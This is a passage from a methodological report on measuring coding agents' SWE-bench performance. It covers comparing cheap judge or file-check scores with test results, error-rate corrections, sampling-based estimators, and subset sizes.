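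## How should a gap between the modes be measured and read?

One score from lite mode and one from full mode show the size of the gap but not its cause. Two more scores can separate the effect of the repository from the effect of the tests, and the verdicts on individual tasks show what kinds of errors lite mode produces. Evaluators who can't test everything can test a random sample of patches or run fewer tasks, and in either case they can calculate the likely size of the resulting error.

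### Running all four combinations

An evaluator can score the same patch in both ways, so getting all four scores takes only two sets of model runs:

1. Choose the tasks, the model, its settings and the cheap scoring rule.
2. Have the model write a patch for each task from the issue text alone.
3. Have it write another patch for each task with the repository and tools.
4. Score every patch with the cheap method.
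5. Run every patch against the tests, and note which patches failed to apply.

The model has to write a patch in both sets of runs, because a harness can't test a file path, the answer Liang and colleagues asked for. Only the model's access should differ between steps 2 and 3. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what has to match when evaluators compare two systems: the repository version, the installed packages, the tool permissions, the time limits and the scoring program. Repeating each set of runs also helps, since one agent's score can vary by several points between runs.

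The invented scores from the first section fill the grid like this:

| | Cheap score | Tests | Effect of switching to tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | 40% | 5% | −35 points |
| Repository and tools | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Effect of adding the repository | +10 points | +55 points | |

The repository raises the test score by 45 points more than it raises the lite score. Because of this difference, which statisticians call an interaction, an evaluator should report all four scores instead of one average effect. The column of test results shows how much the repository helps a model fix bugs, and the row with the repository shows how well the lite score works for real agents.

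The BudgetBench pilot by Rao and Jaggi has only the top-left score. They recommend a larger run with the official tests, which would add the top-right score but neither score in the bottom row.

### Comparing the verdicts task by task

Two scoring methods can give the same average and still disagree about many patches. If lite mode accepts 60 of 100 patches and 60 pass the tests, the two groups could be identical or have only 20 patches in common.

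This happened with the customer-service agents that Li studied. On the retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol reversed the official ranking, while the other three judges put Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead of GPT-4o by 11 to 21 points, compared with the official nine. Averaging the four judges' stated probabilities gave a gap within 0.7 points of the official one because the errors mostly cancelled out, so the average doesn't show whether any single judge is reliable.

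A cross-tabulation shows the errors directly. This one compares the file check from an earlier section with the test results for SWE-agent's patches on SWE-bench Verified. The counts are calculated from figures that Majgaonkar and colleagues published.

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes all the right files | 307 | 99 | 406 |
| Misses a file | 26 | 68 | 94 |
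| Total | 333 | 167 | 500 |

The file check accepts 81% of the patches and the tests accept 67%. The 14-point gap comes from 99 false passes minus 26 false rejections, so the two methods disagree on 125 patches, or 25%.

### Correcting for known error rates

The same table gives the two rates needed for a correction. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of working patches that the lite method accepts, here 307 out of 333 (92%). Specificity is the share of failing patches that it rejects, here 68 out of 167 (41%).

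Let *θ* be the true resolved rate and *p* the share of patches that the cheap method accepts. In these terms, the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate becomes

$$p = (1 - \text{specificity}) + (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,\theta$$

and solving for *θ* gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

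Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and an agent resolves 60% of its tasks. The judge correctly accepts 54% (0.9 × 60%) and mistakenly accepts another 8% (0.2 × 40%), so the agent scores 62%. The correction recovers the true rate of (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%.

The denominator is Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A weak judge has a small *J*, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the other numbers. The corrected rate can even be impossible, such as −7% if the judge in the example accepted only 15% of an agent's patches.

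Evaluators have to estimate the two error rates from patches judged in both modes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected score and a way to divide the labelled examples between good and bad answers to narrow the interval.

### When the error rates change

The correction fails if the evaluator measures the judge's error rates on one agent and applies them to another agent for which the rates differ. For example, a newer agent might also resolve 60% of the tasks but make mistakes that are harder to spot, so that the judge's specificity falls to 0.7.

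| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| True resolved rate | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Judge's score | 62% | 66% |
| Score after the older agent's correction | 60% | 66% |

The newer agent hasn't improved, but the uncorrected scores show a gain of 4 points and the corrected scores show a gain of almost 6. Li proves that, in general, when the old agent's true rate is known, the false gain in the corrected scores equals the change in the judge's score caused by the judge's new error rates, divided by the old value of *J*. Here that is 4 / 0.7, or 5.7 points.

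Li's judges were much weaker than this one. Their typical *J* was between 0.19 and 0.38 on the SWE-bench version pairs, so the same 4-point shift would become a false gain of 11 to 21 points. In 59 of 60 comparisons between an agent and its successor, correcting with the older version's error rates gave a worse estimate than using the judge's uncorrected scores. The correction raised the average error from 3.8 points to 19.5.

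Some of that increase comes from chance variation in the estimated rates, which the correction also magnifies. When Li simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent, the correction still made their average error about 1.7 times as large. For the real judges, the correction made it 5.2 times as large, so changes in their error rates from agent to agent were probably the main problem.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same weakness outside coding, where two judges marked two small models' answers to biology exam questions. The judges' *J* was 0.09 and 0.18 on one model's answers but 0.38 and 0.53 on the other's. In one case, applying the same correction to both models put the wrong one ahead with high confidence.

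File checks have this problem too. In the results of Majgaonkar and colleagues, the agent Prometheus changed all the right files on 82.9% of its tasks. Correcting that score with SWE-agent's error rates gives a resolved rate of 72%, but the tests gave 55%. The corrected score still makes Prometheus appear better than SWE-agent, which resolved 67%. For OpenHands, the same correction gives 61%, and the tests gave 54%.

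Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and reporting the difference between the two values. If the confidence interval for the difference is far from zero, a shared correction isn't safe. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe, because a small sample can miss a real difference. This check requires tested patches from the new agent, which an evaluator could also use to estimate the agent's score directly.

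### Testing a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a cheap score for every item with a reliable score for a random sample. Applied to patches, the method has three steps. The evaluator scores all the patches cheaply, runs a random sample of them against the tests, and adds the sample's average difference to the overall cheap score:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{cheap}_{\text{all}} + (\text{tested}_{\text{sample}} - \text{cheap}_{\text{sample}})$$

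Suppose the judge accepts 66% of the newer agent's 500 patches. The evaluator tests a random 100 of them, and 61 pass, but the judge had accepted 67 of the same 100. The difference is −6 points, so the estimated pass rate for all 500 is 66 − 6 = 60%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the judge's error rates or assume that they stayed the same, because the sample contains the newer agent's own patches.

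The judge makes the estimate only a little more precise. With the error rates in this example, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is about 3.8 points, compared with 4.4 using the 100 test results alone.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse than the test results alone, because the differences vary more than the results do. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the cheap scores a weight, *λ*:

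$$\text{estimate} = \text{tested}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\text{cheap}_{\text{all}} - \text{cheap}_{\text{sample}})$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The program sets the weight from the data, so a bad judge has little influence.

Li used both the original method and *PPI++* to compare an agent with its successor. With 80 tested tasks, the 95% interval for the difference was on average 14.9 points wide using tests alone, 19.8 points with the original method and 14.2 points with *PPI++*. The judges helped so little partly because two versions of an agent mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the tasks where their results differ affect the comparison, and the judges were poor at recognising those differences. Testing more of the tasks where the judge had preferred one version didn't help either, giving an interval of 15.0 points.

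Still, a small set of tests protects against overconfidence. Intervals based only on the judges' verdicts should have contained the tested difference in 95% of the comparisons but did so in only 80%. The *PPI++* intervals contained it in 94% of simulated samples of 80 tasks.

The sample of patches to test has to be random. If an evaluator tests only the patches whose containers are easy to build, the result may not apply to the other projects.

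### Fewer tasks or no tests?

An evaluator can also save money by running full mode on fewer tasks. If an agent has a resolved rate *p* on *n* randomly chosen tasks, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an agent that resolves 60%, the standard errors are:

| What the evaluator estimates | 50 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's resolved rate | 6.9 points | 2.2 points |
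| Difference between two agents on separate tasks | 9.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Difference between two agents on the same tasks | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score, so the interval for a score of 60% is roughly 46% to 74% with 50 tasks and 56% to 64% with 500. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.615 between the two agents' results, the typical figure for Li's version pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing standard errors with every score and comparing models question by question. The question-by-question comparison gives the smaller error in that row.

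These figures treat the tasks as a sample of all the bugs an agent might face. Predicting the score on one fixed benchmark is slightly easier, because the sample is part of that benchmark. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) used published results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified to test how well 100 of the 500 tasks predict the full score. Random samples had a median error of 3.3 points, about what the theory predicts. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) found similar results for a data-analysis agent on a benchmark of 519 questions. Samples of 100, 200 and 300 questions had average errors of 2.9, 1.8 and 1.2 points.

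Choosing tasks deliberately can produce a smaller error than choosing at random, or a much larger one. When Asgari and colleagues spread the 100 tasks across projects and types of issue, the median error fell to 1.8 points. When they chose the tasks that a model judged hardest on several measures, it rose to 25.8 points, because every agent scores lower on hard tasks. Hard tasks are still useful for finding an agent's failures.

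Skipping the tests biases the score, and adding more tasks doesn't reduce that bias. The judge in the earlier example scores the newer agent 6 points too high on 500 tasks and would do the same on 50,000. An evaluator who never runs tests also can't tell how large the bias is. At the median error rates that Li measured for GPT-5 mini, an agent that resolves 60% of its tasks would score about 79%. Testing 50 random patches would almost always give an estimate closer to the true rate than having GPT-5 mini read all 500.

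Running fewer tasks usually saves more money than replacing the tests with a judge, because the agent's own work costs much more than the tests. At the average price that Zhou and colleagues reported, running 50 tasks instead of 500 cuts the cost from about $800 to $80. Using a judge on all 500 leaves most of the $800 to pay, plus the cost of the judge. Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* that random subsets save tokens in proportion to their size. Full runs of six OpenHands configurations used 3.44 billion tokens, and a tenth of the tasks would have used about 345 million.

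A small subset of tasks can give a misleading score. Ayyad and colleagues found that samples of 5% or 10% of the tasks, even when balanced by past results, could miss the full score by up to 35%. OpenHands' developers can limit a run to 50 or 200 tasks, but their software always draws them with the same random seed, so an unrepresentative draw would affect every later run.

A subset that estimates a score well may still be too small to compare two agents. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed public results to find how many tasks it takes to tell which of two agents would score higher on the full benchmark. Huang allowed wrong answers in up to 5% of cases and no answer in up to 25%, and required the subset to include tasks from every project. This took 90% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and even 95% wasn't enough on SWE-bench Lite. Many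 agents on these leaderboards have nearly equal scores, so a few tasks can decide their order. Telling whether one agent led by more than 5 or 10 points took fewer tasks on Lite.

*COMPAS* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method for choosing models, prompts and settings resolved 38 tasks (76%) in a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 35 (70%) for the best alternative. Even if the method solved the same 35 tasks as the alternative plus three more, a difference at least that lopsided would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

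Another way to save money is to predict the full-mode score from cheaper tasks. *PACE* (2026) does this with selected questions that don't require an agent. Across 14 models and four agent benchmarks, its predictions were off by 3.8 points on average, and they cost about a hundredth as much as running enough real tasks to reach the same accuracy. But *PACE* cautions that the error may grow for models unlike the ones used to fit its predictions. Evaluators most need to test new models, so they would still have to run some real tasks to check the prediction.

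### More patches that the harness can grade

A resolved rate can rise because more patches work or because fewer are too broken to test. Writing it as a product separates the two:

$$\text{resolved rate} = \text{share of patches the harness can grade} \times \text{share of those that pass}$$

Shepard and Albrecht report both parts in *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026). They wrote a short guidance file for each project in SWE-bench Verified, telling a coding agent where things are and how to work on them. To improve a file, they had a model invent ten bugs in the project, try to fix each one with a single reply, judge its own attempts and edit the guidance. They repeated this three to five times. Then they gave the guidance to an agent using the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and ran it on all 500 tasks four times.

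| Guidance | Patches the harness could grade | Graded patches that passed | Resolved rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7% | 61.0% | 25.5% |
| First version | 50.6% | 56.0% | 28.3% |
| Refined version | 56.2% | 58.6% | 33.0% |

The refined guidance raised the resolved rate by 7.5 points, and all of the gain came from patches that the harness could grade. The harness can't grade a patch that is malformed, doesn't apply or crashes the test suite before it checks anything. The agent produced about 72 more gradable patches per run with the refined guidance. If 58.6% of those had passed, it would have resolved 42 more tasks, but it resolved about 38 more. The differences in the middle column could be due to chance (*p* = 0.119).

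Shepard and Albrecht conclude that the guidance helped the agent reach the right file rather than write better fixes. They read the 31 issues that only the agent with refined guidance solved reliably, and found that these often named a class users see, while the bug was in an internal module with a different name. But a patch to the wrong file can still apply and run, so a rise in gradable patches doesn't by itself show that the agent found the right file more often.

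The agent also finished its work more often with the refined guidance. When it ran out of steps, a single prompt was used to generate a backup patch. This happened on 14.8% of tasks with the refined guidance and 25.6% with no guidance. Across all conditions and runs, only five of the 96 backup patches that the harness could grade passed. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing in time.

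The same split is useful in the four-way design. Most patches written without seeing the code may fail to apply, as both of the BudgetBench patches sent to the official harness did. Access to the repository would then affect test results largely by making patches gradable. A text comparison would miss this, since it can give a high score to a patch that doesn't apply. Leaving ungradable patches out of the results would hide it too. On graded patches alone, Shepard and Albrecht's agent did slightly better with no guidance.

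### A gain that disappeared when the agent could read the code

Arman and Molybog improved their descriptions of source files without fixing any bugs. They had one model describe a file and another rebuild it from the description alone, then scored the rebuilt file with the original tests. A program then rewrote the describing model's instructions until the rebuilt files passed more tests.

These improved descriptions raised the share of tests passed from 8% to 71% on the 11 SymPy tasks where the model couldn't see the file it had to fix. Descriptions from the original instructions raised it to only 21%. An evaluator who ran only this experiment might expect the descriptions to help working agents too.

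With the source code available, they didn't. The table shows how many tasks the agents resolved.

| Tasks | Model | Number compared | Issue only | With short description | With full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes to several files | Qwen 3.6 | 43 | 14 | Not tested | 11 |
| Django | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Django, from SWE-ContextBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 15 | 16 | Not tested |
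| SWE-ContextBench Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58 | 33 | 29 | Not tested |

The SWE-ContextBench benchmark uses related issues to test whether notes from past tasks help an agent. Arman and Molybog explain the results by saying that a description mostly repeats the file's contents, so it helps only an agent that can't read the file. They suggest that the full descriptions did harm by encouraging the agent to rewrite a file that needed only a small change.

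On the 58 tasks, the agent resolved five only without the description and one only with it. If the description made no difference, each of those six tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. The results therefore don't show that short descriptions hurt performance. A rough 95% interval for their effect runs from −15 to +1 percentage points, so a useful benefit is unlikely.

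Arman and Molybog wanted to show that their set-up could detect a real improvement, so they gave the agent notes from past tasks, which SWE-ContextBench's developers had found helpful. The agent resolved 15 of 29 tasks with the notes and 14 without them. The short description also had a one-task lead on a similar set, which Arman and Molybog treat as no effect, and the lead with the notes is no better evidence of an improvement.

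The comparison also included only tasks where the agent produced an edit in every condition, which removed 41 of the 99 tasks in the largest experiment. Agents with extra text failed to produce an edit slightly more often, so dropping those tasks may make the extra text look better than it was. Counting a missing edit as a failure, as the SWE-bench leaderboard does, would avoid this.

The experiments with and without source code also used different tasks, models and scores. The closest match is the experiment on the same 11 SymPy tasks in which the model saw only the code it asked for. Adding the full description left the average share of tests passed at 94%, where there was little room to improve. It raised the number of attempts that resolved the issue from 14 to 17 out of 33. The descriptions helped far more when the model couldn't see any of the code.
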